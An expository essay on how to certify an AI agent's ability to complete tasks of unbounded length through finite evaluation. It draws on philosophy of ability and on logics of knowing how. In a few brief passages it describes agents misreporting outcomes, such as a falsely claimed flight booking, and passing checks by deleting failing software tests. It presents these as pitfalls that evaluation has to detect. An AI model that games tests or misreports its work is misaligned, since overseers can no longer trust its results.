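# Certifying an AI agent's ability to complete open-ended tasks by finite evaluation

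## What is tested and what is certified

Certifying an AI agent's ability means stating what the agent can do and giving evidence for it. Most of that evidence comes from evaluations, in which people give an agent tasks and count its successes. Every evaluation has a limited number of tasks and attempts, and a time limit. But much of the work that people want agents to do has no limit that anyone could name beforehand. In debugging, for example, a programmer gives an agent a faulty program and its tests, which are small checks that each pass or fail, and tells the agent to keep making repairs until every test passes. Nobody knows in advance how many repairs this will take, because each repair may reveal another fault that the previous one had hidden.

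The agent here is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, together with software that lets it act. An agent is a system that pursues goals autonomously, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union. The agent uses tools such as a web browser, makes decisions one after another in a loop, and works out for itself how to do the job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which prewritten code moves the model from stage to stage.

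A step is one action and its result. An agent fixing a program might run the tests, read the file where the failure occurred, change a line, and run the tests again, which makes four steps. A run is one attempt at one task, from the instructions until the agent stops or someone stops it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and adds that each task needs defined inputs, success criteria, and a grader, the logic that scores the attempt. For repair work, the program's own tests can serve as the grader. The guide also counts the harness, the software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results, as part of the agent. So for testing purposes, the same model in a different harness is a different agent.

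The repair example reflects ordinary practice. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a command, /goal, that takes a condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass". After each turn (a stretch of work that can contain many steps), a second model reads the conversation and classifies the condition as not yet met, met, or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent starts another turn. The user can optionally add a clause that stops the work after 20 turns. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar command, which OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends for tasks with a clear end point but an uncertain way to reach it.

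### Four kinds of task

*Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, distinguishes finite, indefinite and infinite planning horizons, which match three kinds of task that an evaluator may face.

A task is bounded if some fixed number of steps is enough to complete every instance of it. The textbook's example is a two-stage task in which a doctor has time for one test and then a treatment. Correcting a misspelled name in three files is also a bounded task.

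A task has unbounded length if every instance ends but no single number of steps is enough for all of them. One example is reaching a location, where the number of moves may not be known in advance. Another is tutoring a student until they master a concept, because the program's designer cannot know how many exercises the student will need. Repairing a program until its tests pass is a third example.

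Some tasks, such as keeping a legged robot upright or a website running, never end. The robot's balancing module cannot stop once the robot is stable, because the robot would then fall over. No run of such a task can finish in success, so an evaluator can observe at most that the agent has not failed so far.

The fourth kind has no fixed standard of success, regardless of length. OpenAI cites "Make this better" as an instruction that gives its agent no reliable completion condition. Research reports raise the same difficulty because, as Anthropic notes, experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive.

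One assignment can mix these. A prompt in Anthropic's *Loop engineering* tells an agent to check a channel for bug reports every hour, which never ends, and to work each time until it has dealt with every report it found, which ends after an unpredictable number of steps. A user can also add a standard to a task that lacks one. OpenAI rewrites "improve performance" as a requirement that the 95th-percentile response time on one benchmark fall below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests still pass. Anyone can then check that an agent that cuts the time from 180 to 135 milliseconds has not finished. But the evidence now concerns the benchmark, and the user may have wanted something broader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this effect in automated grading, where whatever a machine can score easily tends to replace what the evaluator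 wanted to know.

People use the word "open-ended" for tasks of unbounded length, for tasks that never end and for tasks without a fixed standard, often without saying which they mean. Anthropic, describing its research system, uses it for problems whose steps are hard to predict. The Network's guide calls an evaluation open-ended if it has many possible correct responses, typically because objective grading criteria are hard to define. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) records another sense, in which a task is open-ended if the system must produce an answer instead of picking one from a list, so even an arithmetic problem can qualify. Most of what follows concerns tasks of unbounded length, because the ability to complete them is difficult to certify even when the standard of success is clear.

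### Enough steps for each task, or for all of them

The difference between a bounded task and a task of unbounded length comes down to the order of two words, "every" and "some". Write $D(t,n)$ for "the agent finishes task $t$ within $n$ steps". One claim about the agent is that for every task there is a number of steps that is enough:

$$\forall t\,\exists n\; D(t,n)$$

A stronger claim is that there is a number of steps that is enough for every task:

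$$\exists n\,\forall t\; D(t,n)$$

The weaker claim allows the number of steps to depend on the task, while the stronger claim requires a single number that is enough for every task. The stronger claim implies the weaker, but the reverse fails, as a simplified version of the repair example shows. Suppose each program has $k$ faults, where $k$ can be any positive integer, and each fault is hidden until the agent has repaired the one before. The agent spends three steps on each fault (running the tests, reading the code and changing it) and one last step seeing all the tests pass, so it needs $3k+1$ steps in total. For every program, then, some number of steps is enough. But no single limit $N$ is enough for all programs, because a program with $N$ faults needs $3N+1$ steps.

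For practical purposes, a task has unbounded length when nobody can name a limit in advance and rely on it. People will only ever write finitely many programs, so some number of steps must be enough for all of them, but an evaluator has no way to find that number and could not feasibly test up to it. *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*, by Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, formalizes this with the example of a tree that will certainly fall after some number of chops, though what the agent knows sets no upper limit on that number.

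If an agent completes every task on a finite list, some fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. For example, if it repairs 40 test programs and the longest repair takes 700 steps, then 700 steps are enough for all 40. Results on those 40 programs therefore cannot distinguish an agent that can repair every program within some fixed number of steps from one that can repair every program but has no single limit that covers them all.

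Cut-offs complicate this further. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how long a task, measured in human working time, agents can complete. It describes six independent runs on each task, roughly 1,000 in all, each with a limit on time and on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Such limits are unavoidable, but "repair the program within 20 turns" is a bounded task and a different one from "repair the program". When a run hits the limit, the evaluator learns that $D(t,n)$ is false for that $n$ but learns nothing directly about $n+1$. OpenAI's guide likewise tells users that an agent has not completed its objective just because it has used up its budget.

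Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so $D(t,n)$ has no single truth value for a given task. The usual remedy is to count $D(t,n)$ as true if the agent finishes $t$ within $n$ steps in at least, say, 95% of runs. Both claims can be restated this way, and the gap between them remains.

### Performance, ability and certificate

A performance is what happened in a run. It takes some care to establish, because what the agent wrote can differ from what it brought about. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The second model behind the /goal command runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only from the conversation. Its verdict of "met" is therefore evidence about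 the outcome and can be wrong.

An ability concerns what the agent would do across a range of cases, most of which nobody has tried. Two agents might repair programs in exactly the same way, except that one gives up after 1,000 steps. They would perform identically on the 40 programs above, where the longest repair took 700 steps, but their abilities differ because the agent that gives up cannot complete a repair that needs more than 1,000.

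In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues set an agent to publish an iPhone app, which meant signing the app, releasing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting the app through review. The app is now on the App Store. This one success shows that an agent can do the task, given whatever help it had (they recommend that evaluators document every human intervention), but not how often the agent would succeed with other apps.

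"Can" is ambiguous between succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably. In Anthropic's guide, the first is measured by the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and the second by the chance that all $k$ do. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs at some task and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is $1-0.25^3$, about 98%, and the chance of three successes is $0.75^3$, about 42%. The 98% matters to a programmer who can try several repairs and keep the one that passes, but the 42% is more informative for customers who each get one attempt and want consistent results.

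A certificate is a statement of what an agent can do, with the evidence, assumptions and level of confidence behind it. It has to identify its subject. Carro and colleagues ask for the system's name and version and the conditions of the evaluation, including the auxiliary tools and token budget. An agent that repairs nine programs in ten with two million tokens may do much worse with one million, so a certificate for the larger budget does not apply to the smaller one.

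Certificates come in several forms, and the repair example can illustrate each. The strongest is a proof. In the simplified version of the example, each round removes one fault and adds none by definition, so induction shows that the loop always finishes. If no faults are left, the next test run passes and the agent stops. If the agent can finish a program with $k$ faults, it can also finish one with $k+1$, because one round leaves that program with $k$. These two steps cover programs of every length, which no evaluation could do by trying programs one at a time.

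For a real agent, nobody has a guarantee that each change removes a fault and adds none, so the same argument is a proof only if we assume this. If each repair instead removes one fault but adds $m$ new ones on average, a program that starts with $k$ faults needs $k/(1-m)$ repairs on average, as long as $m$ is below 1. Starting from ten faults, that is 20 repairs at $m=0.5$ and 100 at $m=0.9$. When $m$ is 1 or more, the average is infinite, and above 1 there is a real chance that the work never ends. An evaluator can estimate $m$ from test runs, but the estimate may not hold for larger programs, which may be more tangled.

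An evaluator can estimate an agent's success rate, with a confidence level, without a theory of how the agent works. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 programs at random from some population and the agent repairs 90 of them within its budget. The standard 95% interval for the success rate on that population then runs from about 82% to 95%. NIST, the US standards institute, has published a statistical framework for stating such figures and their uncertainty, and illustrated it with 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. Agents are harder to measure this way because each run costs much more. *Transect* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents over long tasks, reports that a single evaluation produces millions and sometimes billions of tokens, so evaluators can afford few repetitions. However many runs they do, the rate holds only for the population they drew from and the budget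 they allowed.

The weakest form is extrapolation. An agent has repaired programs with up to 50 faults at a steady rate, and someone predicts that it will do as well with 500. The prediction may well be right, but the runs do not rule out a breakdown at 200, and their confidence interval does not measure that risk.

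## What it means to have an ability or to know how

Philosophers and logicians have proposed several accounts of what it takes to have an ability, and an evaluator would collect different evidence under each. Two cases help distinguish the accounts. In a case of lucky success, an agent changes a line at random and happens to fix the program. In a case of blocked ability, an agent that normally repairs programs well has no permission to save files today. Most people would say that the first agent cannot repair programs and that the second still can, at least in one sense of "can".

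### A disposition, or knowledge of a way

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts. He pointed out that a poor player could learn every truth about a game and still play badly. On the usual reading, Ryle took knowing how to be an ability, and an ability to be a complex of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as sugar's tendency to dissolve in water. Ryle's best-known argument is a regress, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives several versions of it. Suppose that people could act intelligently only by first considering some relevant fact. Considering a fact is itself something people do well or badly, so doing it well would require first considering another fact, and so on without end, and nobody could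 ever start. The philosopher Carl Ginet replied that people often use what they know without considering it, for instance when they automatically turn a doorknob to leave a room.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view in *Knowing How* (2001). They argued that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of doing it, that you could do it that way yourself. Their argument starts from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows at least one answer to the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same form, so she needs to know only one way to make it.

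An obvious objection is that a beginner can know of a way to swim without being able to swim, for example because an instructor has pointed at a swimmer and truthfully said, "That is a way in which you could swim too." Stanley and Williamson answer that to know how to swim, the beginner has to think of that way in a practical manner, and not just as what the swimmer is doing. Critics find this obscure. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it clearer by comparing a practical representation to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the machine can already execute. On her account, anyone who knows how to do something also has the ability to do it.

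These views differ on how strongly a good explanation supports a claim of ability. A language model can often explain correctly how to debug a program. For Ryle, that would be at best indirect evidence that the model can debug one, and an evaluator would have to watch it work. On Pavese's version, the evaluator could start from the explanation but would then have to test whether the model can perform each operation in it and combine them.

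Both sides sensibly conclude that the guessing agent does not know how to repair programs, since it has neither a tendency to repair them nor any knowledge of a way to do it. They disagree about blocked abilities. A pianist who has lost both arms still seems to know how to play, and the early defenders of the knowledge view concluded that knowing how does not require ability. Their opponents reply that the pianist keeps a general ability to play and only lacks the ability to do so in the present circumstances.

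Nearly everyone agrees that ability is not enough for knowing how. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes in order to annoy Joe. Joe does not mind the smoke, but Susie always taps the cigarette pack as she smokes, and the tapping drives him mad. She succeeds every time without knowing how to annoy Joe, apparently because she cannot do it intentionally. Similarly, a coding agent could edit a settings file and restart the server, and pass the tests only because the restart cleared some old data. It will keep succeeding as long as old data is the problem, and an evaluator who only counts passes will not notice that the edit is irrelevant.

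### Success on trying, and success in enough situations

On the conditional account, which G. E. Moore made popular in 1912, an agent has an ability if trying would lead it to succeed. Philosophers usually evaluate this conditional by considering the possible situations in which the agent tries, picking those most like the actual one, and checking whether the agent succeeds in them.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, argues that this account wrongly excludes some abilities and wrongly includes others. A swimmer with a cramp would fail if she tried to swim, but she still has the ability. The cramp is what philosophers call a mask, something that interferes with the exercise of an ability without removing it. Adding "and nothing interferes" to the condition would make it trivial, because anyone succeeds at anything when nothing prevents it. The possible interferences can't be listed instead,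 since there is no end to them and they have nothing in common except that they interfere. The account also wrongly includes a comatose patient's ability to raise an arm. She would raise it if she intended to, but she lacks the ability because she cannot form the intention. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that newer accounts based on dispositions have some of the same problems.

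The conditional account also does badly on luck. If the agent has actually tried, the usual assumption is that the actual situation is the closest one. One success then makes the conditional true, which proves the ability even if the success was a lucky guess, and one slip makes it false, which disproves the ability.

Jaster proposes to count more situations. Let $R$ be the set of relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to do the thing, and let $S$ be those among them in which it succeeds. The agent has the ability if

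$$\frac{|S|}{|R|}\ge\theta$$

where $\theta$ is whatever proportion counts as high enough in the context. Jaster calls this fraction the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the track record, which is the proportion of successes among actual attempts. The track record is evidence about the modal success rate and can mislead. Someone who has thrown one dart in her life and hit the bull's eye has a perfect track record and probably a very low modal success rate.

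Whether the blocked agent can repair programs depends on which situations are relevant. If they include situations in which it is allowed to save files, it succeeds in most of them and so has the general ability. It can have this and still lack the specific ability, for which only situations like today's are relevant. An evaluator who reports that "the agent can repair programs" therefore has to say which ability they mean.

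When tasks can be of any length, there are infinitely many of them, so a plain count of situations gives no proportion. Some weighting is unavoidable, and Jaster's full account uses a weighted proportion. If programs with $k$ faults get a weight $w_k$, and all the weights add up to 1, then there is some number $N$ such that all programs with more than $N$ faults together weigh less than 0.01. An agent that repairs every program with up to $N$ faults and none with more has a weighted success rate above 99%. On the success-rate account, it can repair programs, although it fails at infinitely many of them. Anyone who wants to exclude this result needs a separate claim about programs with many faults.

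Recent machine-learning papers define capability in similar terms. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average performance over a population of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and small changes of wording make no difference. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead sets a threshold on the chance of success at each problem, to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of repairing any given program, while another always repairs four programs in five and never repairs the fifth. Their average performance is the same, so it doesn't distinguish them. With a threshold of 75% per program, however, the first agent counts as able to repair all the programs and the second only four-fifths of them.

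A single failure proves little about ability under any of these definitions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some causes other than a lack of ability: random variation in the output, an ambiguous question, and grading software that misreads the answer.

### A conditional account for models

Language models may not try to do anything, so the conditional account needs adapting before it applies to them. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a definition they think most evaluators use implicitly, on which a model can do something if it reliably does it under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing each next token, and the surrounding software. They count only the architecture and parameters as the model, but allow that very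 complex surrounding software may amount to a new model.

They object that this definition counts coincidental success as ability. A model told to output 57 whatever the question is will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. This also happens in real evaluations. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues traced much of its performance to simple rules of thumb, such as answering yes when the sentences share enough words. It did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had largely memorized a dataset that researchers were using to test causal reasoning.

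Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition that stands in for trying. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across questions whenever the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. To test whether an output is directed at the task, they suggest checking that it changes when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, but stays the same under irrelevant changes, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that outputs 57 on command fails this test because it would give the same answer for 24 + 34. A wrong answer can pass, so evaluators can distinguish attempting the task from succeeding at it.

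An evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin's protocol asks many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards answers that were not attempts, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set. They set no numerical threshold for "reliably". It depends on the task, and for something like hate speech even one success may be a concern. They also warn that the evidence is weaker when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

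Luck is easy to handle on this account. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. It will sometimes produce a correct answer, but its output does not depend on the question, so it never counts as trying. To illustrate blocked abilities, they imagine a perfect content filter that stops every harmful output before a user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability in that deployment. They treat training models to refuse harmful requests in much the same way. Such training mostly changes how often a model tries, and its success rate when it does try stays about the same. Prompts can affect either how often a model tries or how often it succeeds when it tries. Worked examples help get the model to attempt the right task, and asking it to reason in steps raises its chance of success once it does.

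Harding and Sharadin discuss several objections to their own account. If refusal training worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model try, most people would say that the ability was gone, but the conditional might still be true, as with the comatose patient. They suggest also requiring that there be some action that the model has a real probability of taking and by which it would succeed. Another objection is that the test for trying relies on irrelevant changes to the wording, and a task like translation may not allow any, because almost every change is relevant. The test also cannot separate two capabilities that produce the same behavior everywhere, and behavior alone never settles which explanation is best. For such cases they suggest looking at the computation inside the model.

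They developed their test for models that take in and produce text, and left open what it should be for systems that contain a language model as one part, which include most agents. Program repair suggests how a test for agents might work. Some agents could make failing software tests pass by deleting them. If an evaluator moves the fault to another file and the agent still deletes the same software test, its behavior is not directed at repairing the program.

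Long tasks, unlike short questions, raise the problem of how to count runs in which the agent gives up, as the agent in the earlier example does after 1,000 steps. If an evaluator decides that an agent that has given up is no longer trying, and excludes those runs, every remaining run may be a success, and the agent will appear able to complete repairs of any length. It will not appear so if giving up counts as failure. Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to register the test for trying in advance, and for long tasks that test should specify whether an agent that gives up still counts as trying.

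### One plan for every situation

The success-rate account and Harding and Sharadin's protocol both judge an agent by how often it succeeds. Logicians who work on planning have a stricter definition, in which an agent knows how to reach a goal if it has a plan that cannot fail.

*A Logic of Knowing How* (Wang, 2015) uses $Kh(p,q)$ to mean "the agent knows how to bring about $q$, given $p$", which requires a plan that cannot fail when $p$ holds. The condition $p$ allows an agent to know how to do something even when it is currently blocked from doing it. A chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake given the ingredients, and our blocked agent knows how to repair a program given permission to save files. Requiring a plan that cannot fail rules out success by luck. A lottery winner did not know how to win, because buying the ticket did not guarantee a win.

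The definition starts from a map of states, each of which is a way things could be. An arrow labeled $a$ from one state to another means that doing $a$ in the first state can lead to the second. If two arrows labeled $a$ leave the same state, the agent does not control which outcome it gets. The map represents what the agent knows about its own actions.

In this logic, a plan is a finite list of actions, such as $ab$ for "do $a$, then $b$". A plan is strongly executable at a state if, starting there, the agent can always perform the next action, however the earlier ones turn out. If $a$ can lead to two states and $b$ is possible in only one of them, then $ab$ is not strongly executable, because the agent may get stuck after $a$.

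$Kh(p,q)$ is true if some plan $\sigma$ is strongly executable at every state where $p$ holds and can end only in states where $q$ holds:

$$\exists\sigma\;\forall s\models p:\;\sigma\text{ is strongly executable at }s\text{, and }\forall t\,\bigl(s\xrightarrow{\sigma}t\;\Rightarrow\;t\models q\bigr)$$

The plan comes first in this formula, so the same list of actions has to work from every $p$-state. Wang illustrates the point with a doctor whose patients all show symptom $p$ but have one of two diseases. One disease requires treatment $a$ followed by $b$, and the other requires $b$ followed by $a$. If we assume that the wrong first treatment is fatal, the map looks like this:

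```
s1 (p) --a--> s3 --b--> s5 (q: cured)
s1 (p) --b--> dead

s2 (p) --b--> s4 --a--> s6 (q: cured)
s2 (p) --a--> dead
```

The plan $ab$ cures the patient from $s_1$ and the plan $ba$ cures the patient from $s_2$, but no single plan works from both. A plan that begins with $a$ kills the patient in $s_2$, a plan that begins with $b$ kills the patient in $s_1$, and the empty plan cures nobody. So $Kh(p,q)$ is false, meaning that the doctor does not know how to cure the patient given only the symptom. Wang contrasts the doctor with a person who is lost on a floor but still knows how to reach safety, because they know that going right and then up leads there from every place they might be.

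An evaluator can easily test for the weaker claim by accident. If every test case came with the name of the disease, the doctor could cure the patients without having to diagnose them. Likewise, if a benchmark's task descriptions give away the cause of each fault, passing it shows that the agent can repair each fault when told the cause, but not that it can do so from the failing test alone.

In this logic, if the agent knows how to get from $p$ to $r$ and from $r$ to $q$, then it knows how to get from $p$ to $q$, because it can carry out one plan after the other. An evaluator could therefore certify the stages of a job separately, provided that each stage ends in a state from which the next has been shown to work. But $Kh(p,q)$ and $Kh(p,r)$ do not imply that the agent knows how to achieve $q$ and $r$ together. For example, an agent may know how to make a program correct and how to make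 it fast, but not how to make it both correct and fast.

To show that $Kh(p,q)$ is true, an evaluator needs a plan and a correct map. A set of successful runs is not enough, because the claim covers every $p$-state and every possible outcome. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) describes a way to build something like the map from the outside. An algorithm queries an agent in a simulator and uses the responses to work out the preconditions and effects of each of the agent's capabilities, ruling out candidate models until, ideally, one is left. But the candidates include only models that the evaluator's vocabulary can express, so the result will omit any condition that the vocabulary lacks.

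The logic also limits $Kh(p,q)$ to tasks that can be completed within a fixed number of steps, because a list of $n$ actions takes $n$ steps from every starting state. This excludes repairing programs when there is no limit on how many faults they can have.

### Plans that react, and plans that look alike

A real doctor can order a test and so follow the plan "run the test; if it shows the first disease, do $ab$, otherwise $ba$". This plan is not a fixed list of actions, so it does not make Wang's $Kh(p,q)$ true, although most people would say that the doctor knows how to cure the patient. *Achieving while maintaining* (2016), which extends the logic to goals that the agent must reach while keeping some condition true, notes that contingent plans like this one make more sense for agents that can observe while they act. In such a plan, each action depends on what the agent believes at that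 point, instead of on its position in a list.

Fervari, Herzig, Li and Wang developed a logic of this kind in *Strategically Knowing How*. According to the survey in *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2023), it combines knowing how with knowing that, and its plans may branch. Knowing how is also local in this logic, meaning that it depends on which situations the agent cannot currently rule out, whereas Wang's $Kh(p,q)$ holds everywhere on the map or nowhere. A branching plan must still prescribe the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. Without the test, then, the doctor is no better off than before, because the plan's branches depend on something the doctor cannot see. Li and Wang later gave a unified treatment of such logics in *Planning-Based Knowing How*.

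The reacting version fits AI agents better, since an agent reads the result of each action before choosing the next. An evaluator can test a fixed list by varying the starting state, but testing a reacting plan also requires varying what happens along the way, so that the runs visit every branch. For example, if an agent's first repair succeeds in every run, the evaluator has not observed what the agent does when a repair fails.

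Wang points out another weakness of these logics, which is that they count an agent as knowing how whenever a good plan exists on the map, even if the agent doesn't recognize that plan as the good one. Areces and colleagues therefore add the agent's uncertainty about plans. In their logic, an agent may not realize that two plans have different results. It then knows how to reach the goal only if every plan that it confuses with the good one works too. Plans that the agent is not aware of do not count, even if they would succeed.

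Suppose a coding agent can either update a database and then restart the server, or restart the server and then update the database. Only the first order works, but the agent treats the two as interchangeable. It knows how to do the job in Wang's logic but not in the logic of Areces and colleagues, even though it will sometimes choose the right order and succeed. An agent that is aware of all its plans and never confuses them in this way has the same know-how in both logics. The difference therefore matters when an evaluator has shown that a method is available to the agent, for example because the right tool is installed, but has not yet seen the agent choose that method consistently.

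### Having a plan and carrying it out

All these logics assume that an agent executes actions without error. The outcome of an action may be uncertain, but when the plan calls for $a$, the agent does $a$. A language-model agent, however, may know that it should edit line 40 but edit line 41 instead, or lose track of a step that it listed correctly an hour earlier.

$Kh(p,q)$ requires success on every possible outcome. If we add such slips to the map as further possible outcomes of each action, a single slip that the plan cannot recover from makes $Kh(p,q)$ false, whether it happens every second run or once in a million. By that standard, hardly any AI agent would know how to do anything of interest.

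Plans that react to feedback help an agent recover from mistakes. For example, an agent that runs the tests after every change can notice a bad edit and undo it. Such plans do not help when the agent cannot see the mistake or cannot undo it, as when it deletes the only copy of a file. If every correction can itself go wrong, there may also be no limit on the number of corrections. Situation-calculus accounts of knowing how can describe this case better because they allow plans with loops.

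The other option is to weaken "always succeeds" to something like "succeeds at least 95% of the time". Wang left probability out as a first simplification and named adding it as an obvious next step. Under the weaker standard, however, certifying each stage of a task no longer certifies the whole task. If an agent gets from $p$ to $r$ in 95% of runs and from $r$ to $q$ in 95% of runs, and the two are independent, it gets from $p$ to $q$ in only about 90% of runs, which is below the standard. The success rate falls further with every added stage, so an agent can have a plan for a long task in which every stage is certified and still often fail to carry it out.

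An evaluator can try to measure planning and execution separately. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, compares a model's success at a task when it receives no help, correct answers to the subtasks on which the task depends, or false answers to them. The same comparison would work for plans. Suppose an agent repairs 60 of 100 programs unaided and 85 when it receives a correct plan for each. About 25 of its 40 failures then come from not finding the plan, and the other 15 occur even with a correct plan. Giving it false plans would show whether it notices that a plan is not working. The split between planning and execution failures depends on how detailed the plans are, because an agent told to "fix the date parser" still has much to work out, while one given the exact edits only has to copy them.

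## Knowing how when the number of steps has no bound

The plans in Wang's logic are fixed lists of actions, so they cannot describe work that continues until some condition holds. Such work needs a looping plan, which repeats some steps until the condition is true, so its length cannot be fixed in advance. An obvious definition of knowing how to carry out a plan excludes looping plans because it is stated in terms of one finite stretch of observations at a time. An evaluator also sees only finite stretches of observations.

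### The agent and the tree

An agent wants to cut down a tree. It can chop, and it can look to see whether the tree is down. The tree will fall after some number of chops, but the agent knows neither that number nor any upper limit on it. Most people would say that the agent can fell the tree, because it only has to chop, look, and repeat until the tree is down.

The example appears in Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. Sardina and colleagues use the same language to state the example exactly. A quantity called RemainingChops is a natural number that the agent does not know, except that it is not 0 at the start. Chopping lowers it by one and is possible only while it is above 0. Looking is always possible, changes nothing, and returns 1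 if RemainingChops is 0 and 0 otherwise. The plan is:

```
while the tree stands:
    chop
    look
```

These assumptions imply that RemainingChops equals some number, so they rule out a tree that never falls. But they do not imply that RemainingChops is below any particular number, such as 10 or a million.

The agent needs to be able to check whether the tree is down. Lespérance and colleagues describe a variant in which it can chop but has no way to check. Enough chopping would still fell the tree, but the agent would never know that it had succeeded. It therefore lacks the ability on their definition, which requires that an agent can reach a point where it knows that the goal holds. An agent that repairs programs without any tests to run would be in a similar position, because it might fix the last fault and have no way of knowing that it should stop.

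### Checking one observation at a time

Sardina and colleagues begin with a definition that seems natural. An agent knows how to execute a plan if it always knows the next action and can perform it, and if, whatever it observes, it can continue this way until it knows it has finished.

To make this precise, they pair the part of the plan that remains with the history, which is the list of actions and observations so far. Let $K$ be the set of pairs from which the agent knows how to finish. Two rules determine what $K$ contains:

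- A pair is in $K$ if the agent's knowledge and the history together imply that the plan is finished.
- A pair is in $K$ if the agent knows the next action and can perform it, and every observation consistent with its knowledge and the history leads to another pair in $K$.

$K$ is the smallest set that obeys both rules. We can call this definition the consistency account because it relies on checking which observations are consistent.

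The word "smallest" prevents circular reasoning. Without it, an agent chopping at an indestructible tree could count as knowing how to fell it, even though the agent would never finish. Each pair would be in $K$ because the next one was.

When the agent follows its plan for felling the tree, each look has two possible results:

```
chop, look --down--> stop
    |
 standing
    |
chop, look --down--> stop
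    |
 standing
    |
chop, look --down--> stop
    |
   ...
```

The problem is the path down the left side, on which the agent always finds the tree still standing. Suppose a set obeys both rules and contains the pairs on this path. If we remove all of those pairs, the rule about finished plans does not require us to put any back, because the agent never knows on this path that the tree is down. The rule about unfinished plans does not either, because from each removed pair some consistent result leads to another removed pair. The reduced set therefore still obeys both rules, so the smallest such set contains no pair on the path.

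The starting point is also on the path, so on the consistency account the agent does not know how to fell the tree. This is Theorem 1 of Sardina and colleagues, and it also holds after any number of chops that leave the tree standing.

The result is wrong because the endless path cannot happen: the agent knows that the tree falls after finitely many chops. But every finite part of that path can happen, because a tree still standing after 1,000 chops may need 1,001.

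Logicians describe this as a failure of compactness. A logic is compact if a set of statements can all be true together whenever every finite selection from the set can be. Compactness fails for the statements "the tree needs some finite number of chops", "it needs more than one", "it needs more than two", and so on without end. Any finite selection of them can be true, because the tree could need one chop more than the largest number mentioned. But they cannot all be true, since no finite number is larger than every finite number. The consistency account covers only finite histories, none of which contains the contradiction.

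Standard first-order logic is compact, so any first-order axioms that allow trees needing any finite number of chops also allow a tree that never falls. Sardina and colleagues exclude such a tree by requiring RemainingChops to be a natural number, which first-order axioms cannot fully express.

Suppose a second agent thinks that the tree may be made of steel. This agent does not know how to fell the tree, because chopping may go on forever. But it considers the same finite histories possible as the first agent does. In each of them, the agent looks any number of times and sees the tree standing, and may then look once more and see it down. A definition that depends only on which finite histories are possible must therefore treat both agents alike. The consistency account says that neither agent knows how to fell the tree, which is right for the second agent but wrong for the first, which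 knows the tree is wood.

### Why the account covers only bounded tasks

The tree example illustrates a general limit of the consistency account. Sardina and colleagues consider plans without loops, in which the agent acts and branches on what it observes but never returns to an earlier line. Every such plan has a longest branch, and therefore a maximum number of steps. They prove that whenever an agent knows how to execute a plan on the consistency account, some loop-free plan does the same job (Theorem 3), and that this loop-free plan always ends at a point where the original plan may stop (Theorem 2). The account therefore never applies to a plan whose number of steps cannot be bounded in advance.

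Their construction follows the original plan and writes down what the agent does. If an action has only one consistent result, the new plan contains that action and continues. If it has two, the new plan contains the action followed by a branch for each result. Suppose, for example, that the agent knows that the tree needs at most three chops. The loop then becomes:

```
chop; look; if standing:
    chop; look; if standing:
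        chop; look
```

The agent knows the tree will be down after the third chop, so the plan ends there, after at most six steps. If the known limit were a million chops, the loop-free plan could take two million steps, and the agent would still count as knowing how to fell the tree. If the agent knows of no limit, it does not count as knowing how, even if the tree would in fact fall at the next chop.

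Kőnig's lemma explains why there must be a limit on the number of steps. If every point in a branching diagram has finitely many branches and every path ends, then the diagram has finitely many points and therefore a longest path. The lemma applies here because the consistency account requires every path to end and, in the setting of Sardina and colleagues, each action has at most two results.

Whether an agent knows how to do a task can depend on how many possible results its observations have. Suppose the agent could read the exact number of remaining chops off the trunk before it started. It would then count as knowing how even on the consistency account, because after one observation it would know the limit for its own tree, although no single limit would cover all trees. Similarly, an agent that can list all of a program's faults at the outset is better placed than one that discovers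 each fault only after repairing the last.

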